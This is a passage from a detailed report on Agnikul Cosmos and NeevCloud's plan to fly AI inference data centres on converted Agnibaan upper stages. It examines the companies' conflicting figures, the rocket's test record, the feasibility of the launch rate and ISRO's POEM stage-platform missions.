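# Agnikul and NeevCloud's plan for more than 600 orbital data centres

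## What the two companies announced

On 12 February 2026 Agnikul Cosmos, a rocket company in Chennai, announced that it would launch a small AI data centre into orbit for NeevCloud, an Indian company that rents out computing power for AI. The pilot would fly before the end of the year, and if it worked, NeevCloud would add more than 600 others over the next three years, according to the news-agency report in Rediff's *Agnikul & NeevCloud*. The pilot has since been delayed. In November Agnikul's chief executive, Srinath Ravichandran, put the company's next launch in the first half of 2027, according to Business Standard's *Agnikul to set up Andhra Pradesh facility for orbital data centre units* (2026).

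An orbital data centre is one or more satellites that run computing work for customers, as servers in a data centre do on the ground. In this plan, each one is a single satellite of a few hundred kilograms, made from part of the rocket that launched it. A rocket has stages stacked on top of one another, each with its own tanks and engines. The lower stage carries the rocket through the thick part of the atmosphere and drops away when its fuel runs out. The upper stage takes the payload to orbit and releases it, then circles the Earth as debris until drag from the thin air brings it down. Agnikul wants to keep its upper stage working after launch, with solar panels, batteries, controls and a radio, and NeevCloud's computers attached. One converted upper stage with one computing module makes a node.

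The nodes would fly in low Earth orbit, which extends up to about 2,000 km in altitude. A satellite a few hundred kilometres up orbits the planet in about an hour and a half. Radio signals reach it in a few milliseconds when it is overhead, but it crosses any one user's sky in minutes, so continuous service requires many satellites.

### Why put computers in orbit

Data centres on the ground need land, a large grid connection and, in many designs, a lot of cooling water, all of which are getting harder to find. McKinsey expects global demand for data-centre capacity to grow by 19 to 22 percent a year between 2023 and 2030, reaching 171 to 219 gigawatts, according to the agency interview in ThePrint's *How Agnikul’s AI data centre in space would work*. Narendra Sen, who founded and runs NeevCloud, says in Computer Weekly's *India aims for the stars with orbital datacentres* that power has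 become the industry's main bottleneck.

Putting data centres in orbit would avoid some of these problems. Sunlight is stronger there than on the ground, and clouds never block it. A satellite needs no plot of land or substation, and it sheds heat as infrared radiation, so it needs no water for cooling. Sen expects nearly all the electricity in an orbital node to go into computing, with almost none used by cooling machinery. Ravichandran also argues that hardware in orbit is more secure because intruders would find it hard to reach. Other companies make similar claims. *Orbital Data Centers*, from the American firm Axiom Space, advertises limitless solar energy and computing without the land and energy costs of Earth.

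A satellite in low orbit usually spends part of each circuit in the Earth's shadow (eclipse), where its solar panels produce no power. Ravichandran accepts this and says the nodes would switch to a low-power mode in the dark, sending data but doing no heavy computing. The satellites also need cooling. A vacuum has no air or water to carry heat away, so all the heat from the chips has to leave through radiators, which shed it as infrared light. Priya Krishnamurthy of Altos India, an Acer subsidiary that works on AI servers, told Computer Weekly that getting rid of heat "becomes a design challenge" in orbit.

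The companies want to do inference in orbit and leave training on the ground. Training builds an AI model by adjusting its internal numbers against enormous amounts of data, and for the largest models it requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly for weeks. Inference means running the finished model to answer a request. It suits satellites much better because each request is mostly independent, so an operator can spread requests over many small machines with fairly low-bandwidth links between them. Sen also thinks inference is the bigger market, with ten times the demand of training once a model exists.

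### The companies and their agreement

Agnikul started in 2017 in the incubator of IIT Madras, one of India's leading engineering universities. Its founders are Ravichandran, an engineer who had worked in risk management on Wall Street, and Moin SPM, an aeronautical engineer who is now chief operating officer, according to IIT Madras' *Agnikul Cosmos*. The company is developing Agnibaan, a small rocket with 3D-printed engines, for customers who would otherwise wait for a spare place on another company's large rocket. Agnikul aims to launch on demand within two weeks, according to *Agnikul’s 3D-Printed Rocket Redefines India’s Space Ambitions* by NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think-tank. A test version of Agnibaan made a planned suborbital flight in May 2024, but no Agnikul rocket has reached orbit yet. The company raised another $17 million in late 2025 at a valuation of $500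 million, according to Evertiq's *Indian startup Agnikul Cosmos raises $17 million* (2025).

NeevCloud, the younger partner, belongs to RackBank Datacenters, an older data-centre business that Sen also founded. Some reporters place NeevCloud in Bengaluru, others in Indore, where RackBank has a site. *Neev* is Hindi for "foundation", according to the company's profile. Rowley, in *RackBank inaugurates new AI Data Centre Park in India*, describes a RackBank site in Raipur with 80 megawatts of power and room for 100,000 GPUs, the graphics processors that do most of the world's AI computing. The initial investment was ₹1,000 crore (₹10 billion). RackBank has also bought six acres in Indore for an 18-megawatt facility, according to Projects Today's *RackBank to expand data centre footprint with land acquistion in Indore, Raipur* (2025). NeevCloud tends to announce large numbers. When it launched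 its cloud service, it promised 40,000 GPUs as part of infrastructure worth $1.5 billion by 2026, as Grey reported in *NeevCloud launches AI SuperCloud in India*.

Agnikul provides the rocket and the converted upper stage, and NeevCloud provides and operates the computing module. According to NeevCloud's press release, which forms most of w.media's *NeevCloud and Agnikul Cosmos to launch India’s first indigenous AI data center* (2026), the lower stage will return to Earth while the upper stage, including its nozzle, stays in orbit. The attraction for customers is that they don't have to design or buy a separate satellite. Ravichandran told Vishwakarma, in *Agnikul Cosmos and NeevCloud plans to launch AI data-centre platform*, that every other concept he had heard of keeps the rocket and the satellite separate, whereas "here we are sharing hardware". He told Prasath, in *Data centres in space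 will be a reality soon, says Agnikul's Srinath*, that Agnikul first floated the idea in 2019.

Sources differ on how firm the deal is. The agency report of 12 February called it Agnikul's "first commercial agreement", as did MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Looks to Orbit for Its Next Data Centre*. NeevCloud's release and Ravichandran, in the interview with Prasath, call it a memorandum of understanding, a document that records what two parties intend to do together, usually without binding them to do it. The Tech Panda's *Launching India’s Sovereign AI Compute Network in Orbit*, which reprints the release almost unchanged, gives no price, number of launches on order or penalty for lateness. By November, Business Standard was describing NeevCloud as Agnikul's "first customer" for orbital data centres, in a story about a new factory that Agnikul plans to build for these centres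 in Tirupati. That may reflect a firmer contract, though the story gives no terms.

### The planned network

NeevCloud calls the eventual constellation ORIOn (Orbital Real-Time Inferencing Network) or Project Orion. It presented the plan at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 (Kumar, 2026, *India Takes AI to Space*), and a model of the node was on display in the exhibition hall. S. Nani, an avionics engineer at Agnikul, told NDTV that the node has solar panels on either side of the stage and a black structure on top that holds the computers (*Uninterrupted Solar Power, Free Cooling*). One face would point at the Sun to collect power, and the opposite face would point at deep space to lose heat.

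NeevCloud's *Project Orion*, on its website, gives the company's fullest account of how the network would handle a request. Routing software would send a user's request to the nearest node, where onboard chips would run the model, and the answer would come back down to the user. Links between satellites would pass data from node to node, and ground stations would connect the network to its users. NeevCloud compares this to a content delivery network, which keeps copies of popular web pages and videos on servers close to users. Computers on the ground would store the models and send them up to the satellites, and developers would reach the network through an ordinary web interface, according to News9Live's *NeevCloud’s Project Orion is sovereign AI compute infrastructure in orbit* (2026).

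Sen told Computer Weekly that repairing a satellite in orbit would probably cost more than launching a new one, so NeevCloud would steer failed or outdated satellites down into the atmosphere and launch replacements.

### The figures, and where they disagree

In half a dozen interviews over several months, Agnikul and NeevCloud executives described the same design, a solar-powered rocket upper stage that stays in orbit to run AI inference. Their announcements are decent evidence of what the companies intend to build, but the companies cannot know how well it will perform until they have built and tested the hardware. The executives gave figures without naming the chip, the area of the solar panels or the result of any test. NeevCloud's website says AI can run on satellites, but supports this only with a general list of things modern satellites can do.

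Some of the press coverage claimed more than the companies did. In The Week's *NeevCloud partners with Agnikul Cosmos to launch India’s first indigenous AI data* (2026), the space analyst Girish Linganna said that Agnibaan's upper stages turn into working data centres and that Agnikul had "already proved this works" with its first launch. That flight, in May 2024, did not go to orbit, so it could not have tested an upper stage there.

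CRN Asia's *NeevCloud and Agnikul Cosmos to build India’s first AI data centre* gives many of the same figures as Vishwakarma and attributes the user and request figures to the companies.

| Quantity | Claim | Who gave it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Mass of the computing module | about 250 kg | NDTV, from the Delhi exhibition, February 2026 |
| Mass of the first satellite | 300 to 350 kg | the companies, in Vishwakarma and CRN Asia, 2026 |
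| Payload limit | 500 kg, of which about 100 kg is the hosting platform | the same |
| AI chips per satellite | about 500 | the same |
| Capacity per satellite | 100,000 simultaneous users, or 10 million calls a day | the same |
| Altitude | 350 to 500 km | the same |
| Altitude | 550 to 1,200 km | NeevCloud at the Delhi summit, in News9Live, 19 February 2026 |
| Power | 10 to 15 kW at first; later 50 kW, 200 kW or more | Computer Weekly, on NeevCloud's plans, 2026 |
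| Response time | under 10 ms worldwide | NeevCloud at the Delhi summit, in News9Live, 19 February 2026 |
| Response time | "sub 10ms", in "optimized scenarios" | NeevCloud, undated |
| Response time | under 15 ms | Sen, in Computer Weekly, 2026 |
| Response time | under half a second | Sen, in NDTV, February 2026 |
| Working life, first flight | one to three months | Nani, in NDTV, February 2026 |
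| Working life, later versions | three to five years | Sen, in NDTV, February 2026 |
| Cost of the first satellite | about $1 million (₹8 to 10 crore) | Vishwakarma, 2026 |
| Cost of the computing hardware alone | "several crores" of rupees | Sen, in NDTV, February 2026 |
| Start of commercial service | 2027 | Ravichandran, in ThePrint, 3 March 2026 |
| Early network | 30 to 40 satellites by 2027 | the companies, in Vishwakarma and CRN Asia, 2026 |
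| Full network | more than 600 within three years | both companies, in Rediff and w.media, 12 and 13 February 2026 |
| Full network | more than 600 by 2030 | the companies, in Vishwakarma and CRN Asia, 2026 |

The masses may appear to conflict only because the reporters heard "satellite", "module" and "payload" used loosely. A 100 kg platform and a 250 kg module total 350 kg, the top of the range for the first satellite. But Vishwakarma's breakdown counts the platform separately from the 300 to 350 kg and reserves the remaining 50 to 100 kg of the 500 kg for "data centre modules", which presumably already make up the satellite.

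The altitudes are harder to reconcile, since the two ranges do not overlap. The lower range may describe the pilot and the higher one the full constellation, but neither company has said so. The choice matters because a satellite at 350 km meets far more air drag than one at 1,200 km and covers far less of the ground.

The response times differ by a factor of fifty, and Sen is the source for two of them. He could have been referring to different things. The round-trip delay, the time a signal takes to reach the computer and return, can be very short for a satellite directly overhead. The wait for a complete answer also includes the model's computing time, which can easily be the longer part. NeevCloud's case for the network depends on the response time. The company says in its release, without giving a source, that over 80 percent of the world's population lives more than 200 milliseconds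 from the nearest AI data centre. Sen told Computer Weekly that the typical delay for data centres on the ground is 100 to 200 milliseconds. Compared with either figure, a satellite that took close to half a second just to pass the signal would be slower than what it replaces.

Ten million calls a day is about 116 a second, or one every 4.3 seconds for each of the 500 chips, which is a believable rate for modest models. The companies offered this figure and the 100,000 simultaneous users as alternatives that depend on the workload. If both held at once, each user could send only one request about every 14 minutes, so "simultaneous" would have to mean that users are connected, with most of them idle at any moment.

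Five hundred chips on 10 to 15 kW would have at most 20 to 30 watts each, less whatever the storage, radio and other equipment use. RackBank's Raipur site, with 80 megawatts for 100,000 GPUs, allows 800 watts each. If the first satellite costs $1 million, each chip could cost at most $2,000, even if all the money went on chips. NeevCloud's plan for its cloud on the ground, at $1.5 billion for 40,000 GPUs and storage, works out at $37,500 per GPU. Chips that run on 20 or 30 watts are used in cameras, drones and cars. Either the "high-performance" chips in orbit are a different class of hardware from those in Raipur, and would run smaller models or run them more slowly, or at least one of the three figures, for chips, power or cost, is wrong.

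Six hundred nodes at 15 kW each would draw 9 megawatts in total, half of what RackBank plans for Indore alone. Later nodes might draw more if the hoped-for 50 or 200 kW versions appear.

NeevCloud also claims in its release that the orbital model will extend the "lifespan of high-value AI silicon". This is hard to reconcile with a first flight of one to three months, or with later nodes that burn up after three to five years with their chips inside. The company promises a "continuous" service too. Because a node idles while it is in the Earth's shadow, continuous service depends on other nodes in sunlight taking over its work, which requires most of the constellation to be in place.

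The schedule was imprecise from the start. "Over the next three years" ends in early 2029 if counted from February 2026. If counted from a successful pilot, it now ends in 2030 at the earliest, which happens to match the date in Vishwakarma. The delay has affected the interim target of 30 to 40 nodes more. Each node is the upper stage of a different rocket, so the target requires 30 to 40 launches. If Agnikul's next flight comes in the first half of 2027, all of those launches would have to take place in the rest of that year.

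### The argument for national control

Besides promising speed and cheap solar power, the companies present the network as a way for India to control its own AI infrastructure. Agnikul said in its February statement that sensitive work for defence and finance could run in orbit "under Indian sovereign control". Sen argues more bluntly that India's AI services, from village health posts to border surveillance, should not depend on "foreign compute that can simply be switched off".

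Moin SPM told Padmanabhan (2026), in *India wants AI sovereignty. Agnikul says that means going to space*, that sovereignty "extends to who controls access to the infrastructure in orbit", and that a country relying on foreign launchers for critical missions lacks that control. He considers the lack of frequent, affordable launches the main bottleneck for computing in space. He also expects a domestic launch industry to help satellite builders, ground-station operators and AI firms grow. Moin's company sells launches, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, though he may still be right.

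The law broadly favours the companies. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the country that registers a spacecraft keeps jurisdiction over it, so an Indian node would stay under Indian law wherever it flew. Axiom Space, by contrast, advertises orbit as a place "beyond national jurisdictions".

The argument's weakness is that none of this requires a satellite. A data centre in Raipur is also under Indian control, and engineers can drive to it. Orbit adds the ability to reach a ship in the Indian Ocean or a post in the mountains without going through a foreign network. Moin is best read as arguing that if important computing does move into space, India will want its own way of getting there.

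Control also depends on who makes the parts. Both companies told Vishwakarma that the rocket and the data-centre hardware would be made in India. But in November Ravichandran told Business Standard that no one yet leads in GPUs fit for space, and that Agnikul is asking "semiconductor majors" to build the chips and bring them to Tirupati, where it would fit them to the upper stage. If those suppliers turn out to be foreign, India would still control whether a node already in orbit stayed on, but it would depend on others to replace the node, which would have a working life of only three to five years. The ground stations raise a similar question, because News9Live describes a global network, which would place some of them in other countries, under other governments.

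### What the network would be for

The companies list uses in defence and border security, shipping, oil and gas monitoring, disaster response, drones and other autonomous machines, factory automation, finance and remote healthcare. The case for putting data centres in orbit is much stronger for some of these uses than for others.

The plan makes the most sense for data collected in space. Earth-observation satellites take far more pictures than they can easily send down. A computer in orbit could pick out flooded villages or an unlisted ship and transmit only those findings. Moin spoke of providing useful information after a natural disaster "within minutes of an event, rather than hours", which would not require a 10-millisecond response time.

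The network is also meant for users whom ground networks serve badly. Sen told NDTV that it is for "people who are not connected", and gave border areas, drones and autonomous vessels at sea as examples. These users first need a radio link to a satellite. The satellite could then, in principle, relay their requests to a data centre on the ground, so a node in orbit is worth having only if it is faster or more dependable than that arrangement.

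NeevCloud's release also mentions factory automation and remote surgery, which are the most doubtful uses. Both need very short, consistent delays, and a factory or hospital stays in one place, so a company can install a computer on site.

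## The rocket's record and the launch schedule

Agnikul has launched one rocket, a small test vehicle that fell into the Bay of Bengal about two minutes after liftoff on 30 May 2024. The rocket that would carry NeevCloud's computers is about 24 times heavier and has never flown.

### Agnibaan

Agnibaan, Sanskrit for "arrow of fire", is 18 metres tall and weighs about 14 tonnes fully loaded. It has two stages, with room for a small third stage under the nose cone. According to Payload's *Indian launch startup Agnikul notches first suborbital flight*, customers can choose four to seven engines for the first stage, so someone with a light satellite pays for a smaller rocket. The engines burn ordinary jet fuel, a form of kerosene, with liquid oxygen.

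Agnikul 3D-prints each engine as a single piece of metal, which saves assembly work and leaves fewer joints that could leak. Technicians then add the pipes, sensors and valves. A powerful engine needs pumps to force propellant into it. Most rockets drive these pumps with a turbine that runs on burning propellant, but Agnikul uses battery-powered electric motors. These are simpler to build and easy to control, though the batteries are heavy. Rocket Lab's Electron, the small rocket that flies most often, has used electric pumps since 2017.

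It is less clear which engine Agnibaan will use. The original engine is Agnilet, and Agnikul is also working on a larger one, Agnite, which is about a metre long. On its product page, *Ready to take your mission to new heights?*, Agnikul puts Agnilet "at the heart of Agnibaan" but also says that Agnite powers both stages. In a company summary dated July 2026, Agnikul still lists Agnite as under development. A late change of engine could explain some of the delay, though Agnikul has not said so.

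### The 2024 test flight

The test vehicle, SOrTeD (Suborbital Technology Demonstrator), was 6.2 metres tall, with one stage, one engine and about 7 kg of payload. Agnikul called off four launch attempts, the last of them five seconds before liftoff, as Shajil Kumar reported for India Weekly. On the fifth attempt, the engine burned for 66 seconds while an autopilot steered the rocket and corrected for wind, according to Agnikul's *Mission*. The company said the flight met all its objectives (Inc42's *Agnikul Cosmos Successfully Completes Maiden Test Flight Of Homegrown Agnibaan Rocket*).

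The flight showed that a one-piece printed engine works in the air and that Agnikul's autopilot can steer a rocket. It also gave the company practice running a countdown from its own launchpad at the Sriharikota spaceport, together with ISRO, the Indian space agency.

The rocket probably peaked at no more than about 8 km, well below the 20 km given in press reports. The flight plan had it peaking 89 seconds after liftoff and reaching the water at just over two minutes, which leaves 30 to 40 seconds for the fall. Even without air resistance, an object takes 64 seconds to fall 20 km, and in 30 to 40 seconds it falls only 4 to 8 km. A rough calculation from the engine's thrust and fuel consumption also gives a peak of about 8 km.

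Orbit is mostly a matter of speed. A satellite at 400 km has to travel sideways at about 7.7 km/s, and a rocket needs a total speed change of 9 km/s or more to get it there, because gravity and air resistance slow it on the way up. The rocket equation gives the speed change that a stage can produce: exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of starting mass over final mass. SOrTeD's exhaust left at about 1.83 km/s, and the rocket burned roughly 220 kg of its 575 kg:

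1.83 × ln(575 / 355) ≈ 0.9 km/s

That is about a tenth of what orbit requires, and SOrTeD used most of it to hold itself up. The gap in energy is wider, since putting a kilogram into a 400 km orbit takes about 33 megajoules, around 400 times as much as lifting it to 8 km.

The engine that flew also differed from the one Agnibaan needs. SOrTeD had no pumps and used gas pressure in the tanks to push propellant into the engine, according to the Department of Science and Technology's *Combustion research at DST supported centre provides base for space tech startup*. That engine produced 6.2 kilonewtons of thrust, so seven would produce about 43. A 14-tonne rocket needs more than 137 kilonewtons to leave the ground.

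The department's account of the 2024 launch first describes the vehicle as a two-stage orbital rocket, then correctly describes it as single-stage further down. Several news reports made the same mistake, which may be the source of the claim that Agnikul has already shown its upper stage working.

### Ground tests since then

Agnikul has spent much of the time since on its engines. It first fired one with electric pumps in 2025, according to NITI Aayog. *Media*, the company's list of announcements, lists two Agnilets firing together for 49 seconds in December 2025, three in February 2026 and four, the fewest Agnibaan can fly with, in May. Agnikul also fired the larger Agnite in March, ran it for 77 seconds in April and announced another engine firing in October. The 49-second and 77-second runs were both shorter than the two to three minutes that a small rocket's first stage typically burns.

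The list does not include a firing of a complete stage, a test of stage separation, or a test of an upper stage converted into a satellite. Agnikul may have done some of these tests without announcing them, but it did not open its facility for testing complete stages until September 2026.

In the same month the Technology Development Board, a government body that funds new technology, agreed to support a reusable version of Agnibaan. The project is to take the rocket from "TRL-4 and above" to TRL-8, according to IANS's *Govt signs pact with Agnikul Cosmos for Rs 200 crore support* (2026). Technology readiness levels (TRLs) run from one to nine. At level 4, the main parts work together in a laboratory, and at level 8, the finished system has passed its tests. Level 4 is the minimum for any applicant under the board's *Research, Development and Innovation (RDI) Scheme* (2026), so the lower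 figure may not be a judgement on Agnikul.

### A schedule that keeps moving

Agnikul originally wanted to launch its first rocket in 2021, then by the end of 2022. After the SOrTeD flight, it aimed for an orbital launch in early 2025, then in the last quarter of 2025. In November 2025 it was planning to put small satellites into orbit the following year, according to the Free Press Journal's *Space startup Agnikul Cosmos raises 150 crore in fresh funding round*. Agnikul later listed orbital flights on its website for the first and second quarters of 2026, but neither took place.

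So the rocket was already years late in February 2026, when the two companies promised to fly the pilot by December.

On 15 July Agnikul announced Mission-02, its next flight and its first attempt to reach orbit. After the rocket's two stages separate, the first will attempt a controlled descent to the ocean for recovery, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Into the Blue* (2026). The upper stage will release a satellite and then try to keep working in orbit as a platform for other equipment (Business Today's *Former ISRO chairman S Somanath joins Agnikul board* (2026)).

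Mission-02 is a lot to attempt on one flight, because Agnikul would be using electric pumps, a cluster of engines, stage separation and an engine start in near-vacuum for the first time, all before reaching orbit. Rocket Lab first recovered a booster from the ocean on Electron's sixteenth flight. A failed recovery would not stop Mission-02 from reaching orbit, but the recovery equipment adds weight to a rocket with little capacity to spare. The upper-stage experiment matters more for NeevCloud, and it can begin only if everything before it works.

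On 13 November Agnikul signed a deal with the government of Andhra Pradesh to build orbital data centre units in Tirupati district, with an initial investment of ₹510 crore (₹5.1 billion). Ravichandran told Business Standard that the centre would be the first of its kind in Asia. He gave no opening date and did not say how many units it would make. In the same interview he said that Agnikul's next launch was "expected to be during the first half of next year". The company had not updated that date as of early December.

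Ravichandran said the launch would demonstrate the reusable rocket and "unique upper-stage technologies". He did not say whether NeevCloud's computers would be on board, and press reports of Agnikul's July announcement don't include this detail either. If they are on board, the pilot will fly up to six months late. If Mission-02, due in the first half of 2027, only tests the empty platform, the pilot will have to wait for another Agnibaan launch.

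### The odds on a first flight

New small rockets usually fail on their first launch. Electron failed in 2017, Virgin Orbit's LauncherOne in 2020, Firefly's Alpha in 2021 and ISRO's small launcher, SSLV, in 2022. Isar Aerospace's Spectrum and Gilmour Space's Eris failed in 2025. In December 2025 the South Korean company Innospace lost its two-stage Hanbit-Nano on its first launch, from Brazil. Innospace had postponed that flight partly because of trouble with an electric pump.

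The most encouraging precedent for Agnikul is Skyroot Aerospace of Hyderabad. On 18 July 2026, three days after the Mission-02 announcement, Skyroot's Vikram-1 reached orbit at the first attempt and released two satellites, according to ISRO's *First private orbital launch lifts off from Sriharikota* (2026). It was the first private orbital launch from Indian soil. Like Agnikul, Skyroot started with a suborbital test flight, in November 2022, and it took three years and eight months to get from there to orbit. The same interval would put Agnikul's first orbital flight in January 2028, so a launch in the first half of 2027 would be quick by Indian standards, even after all the delays.

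But Vikram-1 and Agnibaan are very different rockets. Three of Vikram-1's four stages burn solid fuel, so they need no pumps and have few moving parts, and Skyroot cast and tested the first stage at ISRO's facilities. Both of Agnibaan's stages use liquid-fuelled engines, and several must run together in the first. Electron, LauncherOne, Alpha and Spectrum also rely on liquid-fuelled engines, so they are a better guide to Agnibaan's chances. If Mission-02 reaches orbit, Agnikul will have done better than most of its predecessors.

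A failed first launch would not necessarily end the project. Electron, LauncherOne, Alpha and SSLV all reached orbit on their second flights, six to thirteen months after their first. If Agnikul's first attempt failed in the first half of 2027, a similar gap would put its second between the second half of 2027 and the middle of 2028.

### Whether a node fits on the rocket

The companies say a node weighs about 350 kg. Published figures for Agnibaan's payload range from well below that to well above it, and some sources give more than one figure. The Technology Development Board, for example, says the rocket can lift 300 kg, but it approved its earlier funding for a vehicle with a "100 Kg Payload".

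| Payload | Orbit | Source |
|---|---|---|
| up to 100 kg | low Earth orbit | Agnikul, for the flight once planned for early 2026 |
| up to 300 kg | low Earth orbit | Agnikul, for the flight planned after it |
| 30 to 300 kg | not given | Department of Science and Technology |
| 300 kg | low Earth orbit | Payload |
| up to 300 kg | 700 km | Technology Development Board |
| about 500 kg | about 700 km | Agnikul, on its product page |
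| 500 kg | not given | the companies, in Vishwakarma and CRN Asia |

Some of the spread probably comes from the number of engines, since a rocket with seven can lift more than one with four. The 500 kg figure may also be based on the larger Agnite engine, and the older figures on Agnilet.

If the rocket can carry 500 kg, the 350 kg node fits with 150 kg to spare. If it can carry only 300 kg to 700 km, the node is too heavy, although NeevCloud's nodes may fly lower. Aiming for 400 km reduces the velocity the rocket needs by about 160 m/s, enough to bring roughly 5 percent more mass into orbit, counting the empty upper stage as well as the payload. If the empty stage weighs about as much as the payload, the gain is 30 kg, which raises the limit to around 330 kg, still slightly too little for the node.

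Companies often fly a new rocket well below its full capacity, and Agnikul planned a 100 kg limit when it expected to launch in early 2026. If the same limit applies to Mission-02, the rocket cannot carry a 250 kg computing module for the pilot. Agnikul could still fly a much smaller set of computers to test the idea.

### Two hundred launches a year

Each node is the upper stage of its own rocket, so Agnikul cannot put many on one rocket, as most satellite companies do with their satellites. Six hundred nodes therefore need 600 launches. Completing them in three years would take 200 launches a year, or one every 1.8 days. If Agnikul reached orbit in mid-2027 and had until the end of 2030, it would still need about 170 a year.

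| | Launches a year |
|---|---|
| Agnibaan, for 600 nodes in three years | 200 |
| SpaceX's Falcon 9, in 2025 | about 165 |
| Rocket Lab's Electron, in 2025, including suborbital flights | 21 |
| India, all orbital rockets, in 2025 | 5 |

Agnikul would have to launch more often than SpaceX did with Falcon 9 in 2025, and nearly ten times as often as Rocket Lab, which took eight years to reach 21 launches a year. India has never made more than seven orbital launches in a year. Its most-used rocket, the PSLV, has failed twice in a row, and ISRO hopes to fly it again in early 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *India eyes early-2027 launch of PSLV workhorse rocket after two failures* (2026). More than four months after its Vikram-1 rocket reached orbit, the newcomer Skyroot was still preparing the second flight, as Manorama News (2026) reported in Malayalam.

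NeevCloud would have to keep launching nodes after the first 600 are in orbit. If each lasts three to five years, it would need to replace between 120 and 200 of them every year.

Agnikul's own targets are far lower. According to an August 2025 article that Agnikul lists, the company was aiming for 50 launches a year by 2028. By March 2026, press reports gave its goal as up to 30 a year. At 50 a year, with no other customers, the first 600 launches would take twelve years, and most of the early nodes would have burned up by then. A steady 50 launches a year can maintain only 150 to 250 working nodes, and 30 a year only 90 to 150.

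### Agnikul's answer

Agnikul expects reuse and its own facilities to raise the launch rate. Moin told Manufacturing Today (2026) that the booster would return to Earth and fly on several missions. The stage-testing facility that opened in Chennai in September can run a complete stage for as long as it would burn in flight. Engineers will also use it to inspect recovered boosters before they fly again. A second facility makes more than ten high-pressure gas tanks a month for use on rockets. Moin said the two facilities would help Agnikul "build towards a higher launch cadence", according to Business Standard's *Agnikul Cosmos opens two units, scales infra for reusable rockets* (2026).

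Reuse has worked well for SpaceX, which has flown recovered Falcon 9 boosters more than 650 times, and some boosters as many as 35 times, according to *Into the Blue*. It would help Agnikul a lot too, because most of Agnibaan's engines are on the first stage. Without reuse, 200 launches a year would take between 1,000 and 1,600 new engines, but Agnikul can make only two a week, or about 100 a year.

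Even if Agnikul never had to build another booster, it would need 200 new upper stages a year, because each one stays in orbit as a data centre. Each also needs its own engine, so Agnikul would have to make engines at twice its stated rate. Ten gas tanks a month would not be enough for even one per launch. Agnikul can expand its factories, and printing engines is faster than assembling them by hand, but what it has built so far suits a company that launches a dozen or two rockets a year.

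The government-backed project to make Agnibaan reusable aims at "full-system reusability", according to IANS, meaning that the upper stage would return as well as the booster. But an upper stage left in orbit as a data centre cannot be brought back to fly again until the data centre's working life is over, and NeevCloud plans to burn up its old nodes in the atmosphere.

A larger rocket would avoid this problem. India's LVM3 carried 36 satellites for the internet company OneWeb on each of two launches in 2022 and 2023, with a load of about 5.8 tonnes each time. By weight alone, it could carry 16 nodes of 350 kg per launch, so 600 nodes would take about 38 launches. But NeevCloud would then have to buy an ordinary satellite body for every node, which would add weight and cost, and it would lose the shared hardware that was the reason for choosing Agnikul.

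## Earlier missions that turned rocket stages into satellites

Engineers have been turning used rocket stages into working satellites since the early years of spaceflight. Between 2022 and 2025, India's ISRO ran four spent upper stages as platforms for experiments, under the name POEM (PSLV Orbital Experimental Module). The last carried a small AI computer. So the basic idea behind Agnikul's node works, but ISRO's platforms ran small experiments for a few months at most, while NeevCloud wants 10 to 15 kilowatts for three to five years.

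### What a spent stage needs

An upper stage's batteries, computer and radio normally need to last only until it releases its payload, often less than an hour after liftoff. Keeping the stage useful for months requires several changes.

Operators first make the stage safe by venting its tanks once the engine has finished firing. Otherwise, leftover propellant and high-pressure gas can burst a tank weeks or even years later, and exploded stages account for a good deal of the debris now in orbit. The escaping gas pushes on the stage and can set it spinning. On POEM-3, engineers released the propellant in a controlled way to limit this, according to ISRO's *PSLV accomplishes zero orbital debris mission* (2024).

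A rocket stage that keeps working in orbit needs solar panels, and batteries for the part of each orbit spent in eclipse. It also has to control which way it points, because the panels must face the Sun while the antenna faces the ground. Sensors measure its orientation, and small thrusters, spinning wheels or electromagnets turn it. Its radio has to receive commands and return results for the whole mission, whereas a rocket's radio mostly sends data on the rocket's condition for a few minutes. Electronics can warm up during a short flight, but over months the stage has to radiate as much heat as it absorbs and produces.

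Finally, the stage needs a way to leave orbit, and Agnibaan has a disadvantage. The PSLV's fourth stage, which ISRO uses for POEM, burns propellants that stay liquid at ordinary temperatures, so its engine can restart after a long wait. Agnibaan burns liquid oxygen, which boils at −183 °C and would probably be lost within days from a small tank with no refrigeration. Agnikul therefore can't rely on the main engine to hold a node at its altitude or bring it down years later. NeevCloud's plan to steer old satellites into the atmosphere implies separate thrusters with their own propellant, which would add weight to a node that may already be too heavy for the rocket.

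### ISRO's four platforms

ISRO flew POEM-1 in June 2022. POEM-2 followed in April 2023, as Business Standard reported. The next two flights, both in 2024, are the most useful for judging Agnikul's plan.

| | POEM-3 | POEM-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 1 January 2024 | 30 December 2024 |
| Altitude where the main satellites were released | 650 km | 475 km |
| Altitude after lowering | 350 km | 350 km |
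| Payloads | 9 | 24 |
| Working time | goals met within a month | designed for up to three months |
| Re-entry | 21 March 2024, over the North Pacific | 4 April 2025, over the Indian Ocean |
| Total time in orbit | 80 days | 95 days |

Both stages restarted their engines to drop to 350 km, where air drag would bring them down soon after the experiments ended. According to ISRO's *POEM-3 Mission achieves all its Payload objectives* (2024), POEM-3 met all its payload objectives, and the first three platforms carried 21 payloads in total. All 24 payloads on POEM-4 "worked as expected", ISRO (2025) reported after it re-entered. Agnikul has access to some of the experience behind these missions through S. Somanath, who chaired ISRO when all four platforms were launched and is now an observer on Agnikul's board.

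The platforms were cheap partly because ISRO used industrial-grade parts and a "single-chain" design, which has no backup units. This makes sense for a month of experiments, but over three to five years a single failed part could end a node's working life. NeevCloud would therefore have to pay for backups or accept more losses.

POEM also worked on far less electricity than a NeevCloud node. Its solar cells are mounted on the side of the stage, which is about 3 metres long and 1.3 metres across and so presents about 3.9 square metres to the Sun. Sunlight in orbit delivers 1,361 watts per square metre, of which good cells turn about a quarter into electricity:

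3.9 × 1,361 × 0.25 ≈ 1,300 watts

This is an upper limit because it assumes that solar cells cover the whole side of the stage and that the stage keeps that side facing the Sun directly. Even that is only about a tenth of the power NeevCloud wants for its first nodes. The experiments on POEM-3 included a fuel cell that produced 100 watts and a 320-watt-hour battery (10 ampere-hours at 32 volts). The battery would run a 10-kilowatt node for less than two minutes.

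Generating 10 to 15 kilowatts at the same efficiency would take 29 to 44 square metres of panels, which would have to fold up for launch, open in orbit and keep turning towards the Sun. ISRO's panels were fixed to the stage, so their success is little evidence that the hardest part of Agnikul's power system will work.

### The AI computer on POEM-4

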